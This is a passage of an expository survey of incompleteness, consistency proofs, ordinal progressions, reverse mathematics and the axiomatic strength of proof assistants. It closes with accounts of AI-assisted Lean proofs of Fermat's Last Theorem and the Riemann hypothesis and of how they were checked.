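If W is PA + Con(PA), the conditional would be Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA)). If PA proved this, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. So PA has no selector proof of consistency for PA + Con(PA) or any theory containing it. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed this out to Artemov in 2019. PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some slightly stronger theories, but not for ZFC, and Artemov accepts that Hilbert's goal of justifying set theory by arithmetic remains out of reach.

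Gadsby also identifies which selector proofs the second theorem excludes. He calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs it produces use axioms from one finite part of PA, and PA can verify this. For each finite part, PA proves that whatever follows from it is true. So if PA had a compact selector proof of its own consistency, it could prove that Con_x holds for every x, which is Con(PA). Artemov's selector proof is not compact. More complex proofs D require higher levels of truth, and reasoning about these requires induction for more complex formulas, so no finite set of induction axioms is enough for every D.

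### Whether Con(PA) expresses consistency

Nobody disputes the mathematics on either side. If PA is consistent, it proves each sentence Con_n, and logicians knew this long before Artemov. Gadsby declines to judge whether selector proofs settle the philosophical question. Grobner writes that they do not challenge Gödel's theorem but do show there is more than one way to prove all the instances of a claim uniformly. The 2020 survey is more sympathetic, crediting Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's program to some extent.

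Some of the history supports Artemov. Gödel warned in 1931 against concluding that Hilbert's program had failed, while von Neumann promoted that conclusion. Hilbert's method was to give a procedure that transforms any proof into a form that clearly contains no contradiction, and then to show that the procedure always works. Artemov sees this as a selector proof, which the second theorem does not rule out. However, the philosopher Saul Kripke argues in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021) that Hilbert's approach leads to a contradiction for reasons internal to the approach, if its success is supposed to be provable in the theory in question.

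The main question is whether the series Con_0, Con_1, Con_2 and so on expresses the consistency of PA better than Con(PA) does. Consistency is the single general claim that no number codes a contradiction, and Con(PA) translates it directly. Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that PA proves that consistency is equivalent to the series. But to formalize the truth of every sentence in the series, he needs a universal quantifier and a partial truth definition. The resulting sentence is equivalent in PA to Con(PA), which PA does not prove, and this supports the usual reading.

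The comparison with A → ¬¬A is also imperfect, because a single arithmetic sentence can express consistency, but none can express that A → ¬¬A is true for every A. Arithmetic cannot define truth, so a recipe is the best one can do for A → ¬¬A.

Artemov's objection to ∀x also applies to many other unprovable statements. Gadsby shows that PA has selector proofs of several well-known statements that it does not prove, including Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of numbers always end at 0. Similarly, Q proves 0 + n = n for each number n, and PA can verify a program that writes out these proofs, but logicians do not say that Q proves the general law. One could use "prove" more broadly, but then one would have to do so in all these cases.

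Artemov's work shows that PA can prove something about its own consistency. The second theorem is about a particular sentence, and PA can prove that a program refutes every supposed contradiction. Artemov also argues that this undercuts Lucas and Penrose's case that the human mind is not a machine. But his result gives no new reason to believe that PA is consistent. Someone who doubts PA's induction axioms has no reason to trust the program's proofs, because those proofs use the same axioms. Artemov acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

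Someone who believes that PA's axioms are true already has a good reason to accept Con(PA). PA cannot prove the consistency of the theory PA + Con(PA), even by Artemov's standard.

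## Strengthening a theory by repeatedly asserting its soundness

A mathematician who accepts the axioms of PA as true, and therefore accepts Con(PA), can add Con(PA) as an axiom. They should then accept that the resulting theory is also consistent, and can add that statement as another axiom. There is no obvious place to stop. In a 1939 paper, Turing investigated how much of arithmetic one can prove by continuing this way.

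The process has to start from the belief that the axioms are true, not just that they are consistent. Wrigley (2019) illustrates this in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory* with PA + ¬Con(PA), which is consistent if PA is. Adding the statement of this theory's own consistency produces a contradiction, because that statement implies Con(PA), which the theory denies. If a theory T is sound, however, Con(T) is true, so T + Con(T) is also sound and therefore consistent.

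### Reflection principles

Someone who accepts T as sound accepts not only Con(T) but also the reflection principle that whatever T proves is true. Logicians call the version that appears in Löb's theorem local reflection. Its axioms are

Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A

for every sentence A, and Con(T) is the case where A is 0 = 1. Uniform reflection consists of the axioms

∀x (Prov_T(⌜A(x)⌝) → A(x))

for every formula A(x), where ⌜A(x)⌝ now means the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for x into the formula.

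Uniform reflection is stronger than local reflection because each of its axioms covers infinitely many sentences. Suppose that PA proves "for every x, PA proves A(x)". Local reflection gives A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, one at a time, while uniform reflection gives ∀x A(x). Applying uniform reflection to Artemov's selector proof, for example, gives Con(PA) directly.

### Counting past infinity

Let T₀ be T, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ). If T is sound, so is every Tₙ. Let T_ω be the theory that combines all their axioms. T_ω is also sound, and it is a formal theory because a program can list its axioms. It therefore does not prove its own consistency, and we can add Con(T_ω) to get T_ω₊₁, then T_ω₊₂ and so on.

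Mathematicians continue counting like this with numbers called ordinals. The natural numbers come first, followed by ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and eventually ω·3, ω², ω³ and ω^ω. A successor ordinal, such as ω + 1, comes directly after another ordinal. A limit ordinal, such as ω or ω·2, comes after infinitely many others without directly following any of them.

Rearranging the natural numbers produces many ordinals. If all the even numbers come before all the odd numbers, the order is 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …. The number 1 is in position ω, 3 is in position ω + 1, and the whole ordering has length ω·2. An ordering represents an ordinal only if it is a well-ordering, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence. In this example, a descent from 5 can pass through 3 and 1, but must then jump to some even number. Only finitely many numbers come before that even number, however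 large it is, so the descent ends. The negative integers in their usual order are not a well-ordering, because −1, −2, −3 and so on descend forever.

Transfinite induction extends ordinary induction to the ordinals. Suppose an ordinal has a certain property whenever all smaller ordinals have it. Then every ordinal has it, because an ordinal without the property would have a smaller one without it, and so on forever, but a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end.

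### Gentzen's consistency proof

In 1936 Gentzen used transfinite induction to prove that PA is consistent. The proof uses ordinals smaller than ε₀, the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α. This is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Every ordinal below ε₀ is a finite sum such as ω^(ω+1) + ω²·3 + 5, with the exponents written in the same form. A program can compare two such expressions by comparing their largest terms first. Arithmetic can therefore express facts about these ordinals by coding them as numbers, as it does for proofs.

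Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA and gave a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

One part of the procedure removes uses of induction. Suppose a proof establishes A(x) for every x by induction, but then uses only A(5). The procedure replaces the induction with separate proofs of A(0), of A(0) → A(1), and so on up to A(4) → A(5). The new proof may be much longer, but its ordinal is smaller, roughly because an induction counts as infinitely many steps and the replacement has only five.

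According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh 2021), logicians almost universally regard everything in Gentzen's proof of Con(PA) as finitary except the assumption that there is no infinite descent below ε₀. PA proves transfinite induction up to any particular ordinal below ε₀, such as ω^(ω^ω), but not up to ε₀ itself, because it would then prove Con(PA). Induction up to a smaller ordinal is not enough for Gentzen's proof, since PA could then carry out the proof and establish its own consistency. The ordinal ε₀ therefore measures the strength of PA, and logicians have since found corresponding ordinals for many stronger theories.

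Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent will not convince someone who doubts that every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ ends. But it replaces a claim about all proofs in PA with a claim about one ordering.

### Names for ordinals

Con(T_ω) is a sentence of arithmetic, so it must contain a description of the axioms of T_ω. Different programs can list the same axioms, and T may be unable to prove that their lists are the same. The choice of description can determine whether a theory proves a consistency statement, as Feferman showed with an unusual description of PA's axioms.

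The series therefore needs a system of ordinal notations, which are numbers that code descriptions of ordinals. Turing and Feferman both used a system devised by Kleene, which has three rules:

1. 0 is the notation for the ordinal 0.
2. If n is a notation for α, then 2ⁿ is a notation for α + 1.
3. If program number e outputs a notation for every input 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each notation leads to the next by these rules, then 3·5ᵉ is a notation for the limit of the ordinals they name.

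The ordinals 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have the notations 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. Each finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many. One program that defines ω outputs 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on, and another outputs 0, 2, 16 and so on. Many different programs also have the same output.

Let T(a) be the theory at the stage with notation a. T(0) is T, T(2ⁿ) is T(n) + Con(T(n)), and T(3·5ᵉ) combines the theories T(n) for every notation n that program e outputs. This definition refers to itself, but the diagonal lemma provides an arithmetical formula that satisfies it. The formula describes a set of axioms for every number a, even if a is not a correct notation.

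### Turing's theorem

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that T(a) proves the sentence. But his proof shows that the added consistency statements are not what establishes the sentence, so the theorem does not show that adding them can overcome incompleteness, even for statements as simple as Goldbach's conjecture.

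The construction works in the same way for any Π1 sentence. For Goldbach's conjecture, take a program with number e that does the following on input n:

- It checks every even number from 4 up to n.
- If each of them is the sum of two primes, it outputs the notation for the finite ordinal n.
- If one of them is not, it outputs 2^(3·5ᵉ).

The program uses its own number e, which is possible by a construction like that of the diagonal lemma. Let b = 3·5ᵉ and a = 2ᵇ. The program outputs a if it finds a counterexample. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program outputs 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on forever, so b is a notation for ω and a for ω + 1.

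T(a) is T(b) + Con(T(b)), and it proves Goldbach's conjecture as follows:

1. Suppose that the conjecture is false. Then for some input the program outputs a.
2. T(b) combines all the theories whose notations the program outputs, so it includes T(a).
3. Con(T(b)) is an axiom of T(a), so T(b) proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T(b) is inconsistent.
5. But Con(T(b)) is an axiom of T(a), so T(b) is consistent. This is a contradiction, so the conjecture is true.

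PA can prove the second theorem for such theories, so all of this is reasoning that T(a) can carry out if T contains PA.

The argument does not assume that Goldbach's conjecture is true, so T(a) proves the conjecture either way. If the conjecture is false, T(a) is inconsistent and proves everything. To trust the proof, one must know that a is a correct notation, which means knowing that the program never finds a counterexample, and therefore that Goldbach's conjecture is true. The proof does not use the finite stages T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on.

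Turing wrote that the "completeness theorem as usual is of no value". He had hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the ordinal of the first stage that proves it, but the completeness theorem undermines this. Even if T(c) is at a stage far beyond ω + 1, Con(T(c)) is a true Π1 sentence as long as T(c) is sound, so the theory at a suitable notation for ω + 1 already proves it.

However, no single notation works for every true Π1 sentence. If the notation a is correct and T is sound, then T(a) is a sound formal theory, so its Gödel sentence is a true Π1 sentence that it does not prove.

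### Standard notations

Turing suggested that the idea of depth might survive if one fixed a notation for a large ordinal and used only the notations below it. Later results support this. Walsh describes work by the logician Lev Beklemishev that starts from a theory much weaker than PA and adds consistency statements using the standard notations for ordinals below ε₀. The resulting theories together prove exactly the Π1 sentences that PA proves. The corresponding ordinal for PA + Con(PA) is ε₀·2. So with standard notations, the number of consistency statements needed gives the same measure of PA's strength as Gentzen's proof.

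As Turing pointed out, fixing the notations in advance also means that all the theories in the series are part of one formal theory. By the first incompleteness theorem, that theory leaves some true Π1 sentences unproved.

Nobody has found a general definition that separates standard notations from contrived ones like Turing's. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, show that allowing only orderings that are very easy to compute does not work, because one can hide an unsolved problem in an ordering that a program can compute in little more than the time it takes to read the numbers. They also conclude that allowing only orderings that even simpler machines can recognize does not solve the problem of definition.

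### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that repeating local reflection would also reach true sentences more complicated than Π1. Feferman refuted this in 1962. Local reflection adds axioms of the form Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A to a theory T. If T does not prove A, then ¬Prov_T(⌜A⌝) is a true Π1 sentence that implies the axiom. If T proves A, then the axiom follows from A. So if the series starts with PA, everything provable at any stage also follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences. This set of consequences is definable in arithmetic, because a Π1 sentence is true exactly if Q does not refute it. If the set included all true sentences, truth would be definable in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

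With uniform reflection, Feferman proved that every true arithmetical sentence is provable at some stage. The stages needed are all below the ordinal ω^(ω^ω), according to *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule* (2021), which restates the theorem. Feferman's own proof is long and difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a shorter one, which uses orderings computed by a program instead of Kleene's notations:

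1. For every arithmetical sentence A, there is a computable ordering that is a well-ordering exactly if A is true.
2. Transfinite induction along this ordering implies A.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along the ordering, and then once more, proves transfinite induction along it.

For Π1 sentences, a simple ordering devised by Georg Kreisel illustrates the first two steps. Take Goldbach's conjecture again. If x is smaller than y, put x before y unless there is a counterexample smaller than x, in which case put y before x. If the conjecture is true, this is the usual ordering of the natural numbers. But if n were the first counterexample, the ordering would be

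0, 1, 2, …, n, …, n + 3, n + 2, n + 1,

in which n + 1, n + 2, n + 3 and so on form an infinite descending sequence. Anyone who assumes transfinite induction along this ordering can therefore prove the conjecture. More complicated sentences require more complicated orderings.

The third step works roughly as follows. Suppose that an element of the ordering has some property whenever all earlier elements have it. If, for every b before a, the theory at stage b proves that b has the property, then uniform reflection at stage a shows that all these elements have it, and so a has it too. Löb's theorem lets us turn this argument into a proof within the theories themselves.

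Pakhomov and colleagues also determine how long the orderings need to be. A Π3 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …", followed by a property that a program can check. A Π5 sentence has five of these alternating "for every" and "there is" phrases instead of three. A series of length ω + 1 is enough to prove any true Π3 sentence, and one of length ω² + 1 is enough for any true Π5 sentence. With Kleene's notations, length ω² + 1 is enough for Π3 sentences and ω³ + 1 for Π5 sentences.

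These lengths are very small compared with ε₀, but this does not mean such sentences are easy to prove. As in Turing's theorem, one has to know that the ordering is a well-ordering, which is equivalent to the sentence itself.

### Different routes through the notations

Someone who repeatedly extends a theory has to choose among infinitely many notations at every limit ordinal. A path is a sequence of choices in which each notation leads to the next by Kleene's rules. Feferman showed that along some paths, the theories together prove every true arithmetical sentence. But according to Walsh, identifying such a path is even harder than identifying the true arithmetical sentences.

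Feferman and Clifford Spector proved in 1962 that the theories along some other paths leave a true Π1 sentence unproved, even though these paths include a notation for every ordinal that has one. By Turing's theorem, a theory on another path proves the same sentence at stage ω + 1. Which sentences one can prove therefore depends at least as much on the choice of notations as on how far one goes.

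No program can list the correct notations. Given any Π1 sentence, a program can construct Turing's number a, which is a correct notation exactly if the sentence is true. A program that listed the correct notations could therefore be used to list the true Π1 sentences. Adding these sentences to Q would give a sound formal theory that proves every true Π1 sentence. This is impossible, because the theory's own Gödel sentence would be a true Π1 sentence that it does not prove. The argument uses only notations for ω + 1, so no program can list even those.

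The same is true of more complicated sentences. Wrigley cites the logician Torkel Franzén's mechanical procedure for turning any arithmetical sentence into a number that is a correct notation if and only if the sentence is true. Anyone who could always recognize correct notations could therefore settle every question of arithmetic.

### Requiring each stage to justify the next

To avoid relying on unexplained knowledge of the notations, one can require a proof that each one describes a well-ordering. One can then use a stage only if an earlier stage has proved this about its notation. Feferman called a series that obeys this rule autonomous.

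The rule excludes Turing's trick, because one could use his notation for ω + 1 only after proving that the program never finds a counterexample, and this would already prove Goldbach's conjecture. But the rule also makes the process mechanical. A program can start with T, search for proofs that further notations are sound, add the corresponding theories, and repeat. It eventually lists everything provable at any permitted stage. All these theorems therefore belong to a single formal theory, which is incomplete if it is consistent.

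With the standard notations, PA proves transfinite induction up to every ordinal below ε₀, so the rule allows uniform reflection to be repeated up to any stage below ε₀. One use of uniform reflection extends provable induction to every ordinal below ε₁, the next solution of ω^β = β after ε₀. Stage α extends it to every ordinal below ε_α, the solution numbered α when ε₀ is number 0. The stages below ε₀ therefore justify every stage below the solution numbered ε₀, and those justify still later stages. The process stops at the first ordinal α equal to ε_α, because stages below α prove induction only for ordinals below α.

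In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently analyzed this process for theories that, unlike PA, can refer to sets of numbers and so can state directly that an ordering has no infinite descending sequence. Beklemishev and Pakhomov mention an ordering that has an infinite descending sequence even though PA proves every arithmetical case of transfinite induction along it.

Each stage of Feferman and Schütte's series introduces new sets of numbers, defined by referring only to sets from earlier stages. A definition cannot refer to all sets, since these would include the set being defined. Philosophers call this restriction predicativity, and some mathematicians have adopted it because they do not accept that all sets of numbers form a completed totality.

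This process goes far beyond the first ordinal α for which α = ε_α, but it also stops, at an ordinal called Γ₀ (pronounced "gamma-nought"). To define Γ₀, let φ₀(α) be ω^α. Let φ₁ list, in order, the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, which are ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Let φ₂ list the ordinals that φ₁ leaves unchanged. In general, for β greater than 0, φ_β lists the ordinals that φ_γ leaves unchanged for every γ smaller than β. Γ₀ is the smallest ordinal α for which φ_α(0) = α. It cannot be reached from smaller ordinals by addition and the functions φ_β with β smaller than Γ₀.

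Feferman and Schütte showed that for each ordinal below Γ₀, some permitted stage proves that the ordinal is sound in its standard notation, but no permitted stage proves this for Γ₀ itself. They concluded that Γ₀ marks the limit of predicative reasoning. Someone who trusts all the permitted stages can go further by accepting them all at once and asserting that everything they prove is true. This step also uses reflection, but it relies on a judgment about the whole series that no permitted stage can justify.

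### Who can recognize a correct notation

Turing did not expect to eliminate such judgments. He distinguished ingenuity, the skill of arranging a proof, from intuition, which he described as making spontaneous judgments that do not result from conscious reasoning. Since Gödel's theorem rules out a complete mechanical system, Turing aimed to confine intuition to one kind of step, recognizing that a notation is correct, and to make every other step mechanical.

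No mechanical procedure can recognize every correct ordinal notation, but it does not follow that people can. Mathematicians know that the standard notations for ordinals up to ε₀ and Γ₀ are correct, but they know this from proofs, each of which can be expressed in some formal theory. ZFC, for example, proves that both ordinals are well-ordered. For ordinals that ZFC cannot handle, mathematicians would need stronger principles, such as large cardinal axioms.

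If people could recognize every correct notation, by Feferman's theorem they could in principle prove every arithmetical truth. If instead some program could list all the notations that people can recognize, everything they could prove in this way would belong to one formal theory. The theorems of Turing and Feferman do not settle which of these is true, or whether neither is. Wrigley uses this point against the claim that the mind is not a machine, and notes that nobody has described how even an idealized mathematician could recognize every correct notation.

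## The axioms that accepted proofs rely on

We can more easily find out which axioms accepted proofs rely on than what an idealized mathematician could recognize as correct. The usual official answer is ZFC, but few mathematicians write proofs in it. An ordinary proof is an argument in words and symbols for readers who can fill in the missing steps. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, discusses the philosopher Yehuda Rav's distinction between such proofs and formal derivations. For Rav, the value of an ordinary proof goes well beyond certifying the theorem, because the proof also conveys methods and ideas. Most mathematicians assume that a patient enough expert could expand any correct proof into a derivation from ZFC.

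### Reverse mathematics

Most theorems need much less than ZFC. Harvey Friedman started reverse mathematics in the 1970s to find the weakest axioms that suffice for a given theorem, and Stephen Simpson and others developed it. Researchers first prove the theorem from some axioms, then prove those axioms from the theorem, using only a weak base theory. If both steps succeed, no weaker axioms will do.

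The language has variables for natural numbers and for sets of natural numbers, which can code real numbers, sequences and continuous functions. The base theory, RCA₀, has the basic axioms of arithmetic, induction for Σ1 formulas, and axioms that a set exists if a program can decide which numbers belong to it, possibly by consulting sets already given. One structure that satisfies RCA₀ contains all the natural numbers but only the computable sets, meaning those that a program can decide without consulting other sets.

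Reverse mathematics has five main systems, and each includes the axioms of the one before:

| System | Sets that exist | A theorem at this level |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | those a program can compute from given sets | A continuous function that goes from negative to positive has a zero |
| WKL₀ | also an infinite path through any infinite tree of 0s and 1s | Every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has an upper bound |
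| ACA₀ | also every set that an arithmetical formula defines | Every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit |
| ATR₀ | also the results of repeating such definitions along any well-ordering | Of any two countable well-orderings, one is an initial part of the other, or they match |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | also sets whose definitions begin with "for every set of numbers" | Every closed set of real numbers consists of a countable set and a closed set without isolated points |

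RCA₀ proves the first theorem, and each of the others is equivalent over RCA₀ to the system in its row.

The theorem about limits shows how a proof in the reverse direction works. Let f be a function that lists natural numbers without repetition, and let sₙ be the sum of the fractions 1/2^f(i) for every i up to n. If f lists 3, 0, 5 and so on, the sums are 0.125, 1.125, 1.15625 and so on. They increase but never exceed 2. Suppose they have a limit s. To find out whether f ever lists m, we can find an n such that s − sₙ is less than 1/2^m. If m appeared after position n, it would add 1/2^m to the sum and push it past s. So m is on the list only if it appears by position n.

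Anyone who has the limit can therefore decide which numbers f lists. If f lists the codes of the programs that eventually stop when run on their own code, knowing the limit would solve the halting problem, so the limit is not computable. In the structure with only computable sets, this sequence has no limit, so RCA₀ does not prove the theorem. The same calculation, carried out in RCA₀, derives ACA₀'s axioms from the theorem.

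Incompleteness shows that WKL₀ is stronger than RCA₀. The argument uses a tree in which each branch of length n answers "yes" or "no" to the first n sentences in a numbered list of the sentences of PA's language. The tree contains a branch exactly when no proof with a code below n derives a contradiction from PA together with the branch's answers. A program can construct this tree. If PA is consistent, the tree is infinite, and any infinite path through it is a complete, consistent extension of PA. No program can list such an extension, so no infinite path is computable.

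ACA₀ proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. WKL₀ proves only those that follow from PA with induction restricted to Σ1 formulas, but it still proves many basic theorems of analysis, so Simpson described it as a partial realization of Hilbert's program. ATR₀ has the proof-theoretic ordinal Γ₀, which Feferman and Schütte also found for predicative reasoning.

Many theorems from different fields are equivalent to one of these systems, but some are not. One form of Ramsey's theorem is that if every pair of natural numbers is colored red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same color. ACA₀ proves this theorem but does not follow from it, and neither the theorem nor WKL₀ implies the other.

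### A theorem that needs very large sets

Some theorems about sequences of numbers need stronger axioms than any of these systems has. Suppose two players take turns choosing natural numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to an agreed set. Borel sets are built from sets whose membership depends only on the first few numbers of a sequence, by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Borel determinacy is the theorem that for every Borel set, one of the two players has a winning strategy.

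Donald Martin proved Borel determinacy in 1975, using ZFC. Four years earlier, Friedman had shown that any proof would need the axioms of replacement. Under these axioms, if a formula assigns a set to each member of a given set, the assigned sets together form a set. Without replacement, one can start with the set of natural numbers and form the set of its subsets, then the set of all subsets of that set, and so on for any finite number of steps. Friedman showed that a proof of Borel determinacy has to continue this process through all the countable ordinals.

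Borel determinacy, a theorem about infinite games with numbers, depends on axioms about much larger sets. This is unusual, because most mathematics outside set theory makes little use of the replacement axioms.

### Grothendieck universes

In the 1960s, while rebuilding algebraic geometry, Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators relied on an assumption that goes beyond ZFC. They wanted to treat collections such as all sets, or all structures of some kind on a space, as single objects that they could use in further constructions. But in ZFC, no set contains all sets. Grothendieck therefore worked inside a universe, a set so large that the usual operations on its members always produce another member. If a set x belongs to a universe, so do the members of x, the set of subsets of x, and the union of any family of members of the universe indexed by x. "All sets" then means all members of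 the universe, and these form a set.

If a universe contains the set of natural numbers, all the axioms of ZFC are true in it. A proof in ZFC that such a universe exists would therefore also prove that ZFC is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, no such proof exists unless ZFC is inconsistent. The size of such a universe is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, meaning an uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller ones by taking all subsets or by combining fewer sets of smaller size. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the same argument for these cardinals.

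Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he completed in 1994 with Richard Taylor, cites results from this literature, so taken literally it assumes more than ZFC. The theorem is a Π1 sentence stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number greater than 2. It would be surprising if proving it required inaccessible cardinals.

Feferman showed in 1969 how to avoid universes in many such arguments. For any finite list of formulas, ZFC proves that there is a set in which these formulas are true of the same members as in the world of all sets. Because a proof contains only finitely many formulas, one can add a name for a set that agrees with the world of all sets on every formula, without making any new statement about ordinary sets provable. This set can replace a universe unless the argument uses closure under families that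 no formula defines.

The philosopher Colin McLarty went further in 2020, reconstructing Grothendieck's general methods in a theory with the strength of finite-order arithmetic. Finite-order arithmetic deals with numbers, sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on through any finite number of levels, and it is much weaker than ZFC. The logician Angus Macintyre has outlined how a central part of Wiles's argument might be carried out in PA. Friedman conjectured in 1999 that a small fragment of PA proves every theorem about finite objects in the *Annals of Mathematics*, where Wiles's proof appeared. The expectation that PA proves Fermat's Last Theorem is well supported, but nobody has written out a full proof in PA.

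### The theories behind proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs that a small component called the kernel checks line by line. Each proof assistant therefore implements a particular formal theory, and these theories differ in strength:

| System | Theory | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | Based on Martin-Löf's constructive type theory | Far weaker than ZF |
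| Isabelle/HOL | Higher-order logic, with finite levels of sets above the numbers | Weaker than ZFC, which proves it consistent |
| Rocq, formerly Coq | A constructive type theory to which users can add classical axioms | With choice, about the same as Lean |
| Lean | The same kind of type theory with three added axioms | ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals |
| Mizar | Set theory in which every set belongs to a universe | Stronger than Lean, whose consistency it proves |

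In a type theory every object belongs to a type, and a proposition is a type whose members are its proofs. In a constructive theory, a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it, and "A or not A" is not generally available. Lean's three added axioms make its mathematics classical:

- *propext*: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- *Quot.sound*: if one groups objects by a relation, related objects end up in the same group.
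- *Classical.choice*: if a type has a member, one can pick one.

With the other two axioms, choice implies that every proposition is either true or false.

Lean's strength comes from its universes as well as these axioms. Its types belong to universes called Type 0, Type 1, Type 2 and so on, which serve much the same purpose as Grothendieck's. In 2019 Mario Carneiro interpreted Lean's types as sets and its universes as Grothendieck universes. Benjamin Werner had already interpreted set theory in a similar type theory by treating a set as a tree with a smaller tree for each member. The empty set is a tree without branches, and two trees count as the same set if every branch of each matches a branch of the other.

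Together, these translations show that Lean is consistent exactly if ZFC is consistent with the axioms that there is at least one inaccessible cardinal, at least two, and so on. The axiom that there are infinitely many is stronger. It implies that the listed axioms are consistent with ZFC, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and a universe above the first n inaccessible cardinals satisfies the first n axioms.

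Two theories can prove different theorems even if each is consistent whenever the other is. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of ZFC and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), where a proof in the second theory gives little reason to believe a statement. They prove that Lean and ZFC with the listed axioms agree on every sentence about numbers and sets of numbers. For example, if Lean proves the twin prime conjecture, so does set theory with enough inaccessible cardinals. The sentence must be translated in the usual way, because Lean can also construct a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) whose "natural numbers" satisfy false arithmetical sentences.

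Isabelle/HOL cannot prove Borel determinacy without further axioms, because higher-order logic can be translated into set theory without the axiom of replacement. Sven Manthe has proved the theorem in Lean. But most mathematics can be formalized in either system, and users choose between them mainly for their libraries and tools.

In August 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. The proof has over 13.4 million lines and follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. It uses only Lean's standard axioms. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that some intermediate results are narrower than those in the literature because they cover only the particular curves that the argument needs. Specializing results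 this way is also how one would reduce the axioms required, but a proof in Lean does not show that PA is enough.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the formal statement became part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The formal statement is that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the function has no value there and Lean has to assign one.

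The Lean community verified the proof within a day, using four tests that Buzzard had proposed in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

The last test matters because a program with a bug may accept a text that is not a proof in the theory it implements. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker by exploiting such a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the response, a checker called con-leche with a mathematical proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Lean checked that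 proof, which assumes that a certain set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a Lean proof without one would in effect prove Lean's consistency in Lean, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out if Lean is consistent.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on the axioms *propext*, *Quot.sound* and *Classical.choice*. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem of Lean's type theory and, by Bresolin and Mamino's result, of ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

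Accepting the result requires less trust in these axioms than it might seem. Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every positive whole number n,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ),

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A program could detect any violation by calculating to enough decimal places, so the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. A consistent theory that contains Q proves no false Π1 sentence, so anyone who believes that Lean's theory is consistent has reason to accept the Riemann hypothesis, even if they do not believe in inaccessible cardinals. Consistency alone would not be enough for the twin prime conjecture, because that is not known to be equivalent to a Π1 sentence.

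The list of three axioms does not identify the weakest theory that proves the hypothesis. Lean lists only axioms that someone has added by name. Universes are part of the theory itself, so the list never shows how many a proof uses. Even without the three axioms, Lean's theory is strong. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves in Lean, using only two universes and no added axioms, that ZF is consistent if every proposition is true or false. The list is also nearly the same for most substantial theorems in Mathlib, including ones provable in PA, because the library uses choice wherever it is convenient.

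Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten version of the proof five days later, which Rubinstein (2026) checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The new version has about 76,000 lines and proves the same statements from the same three axioms.

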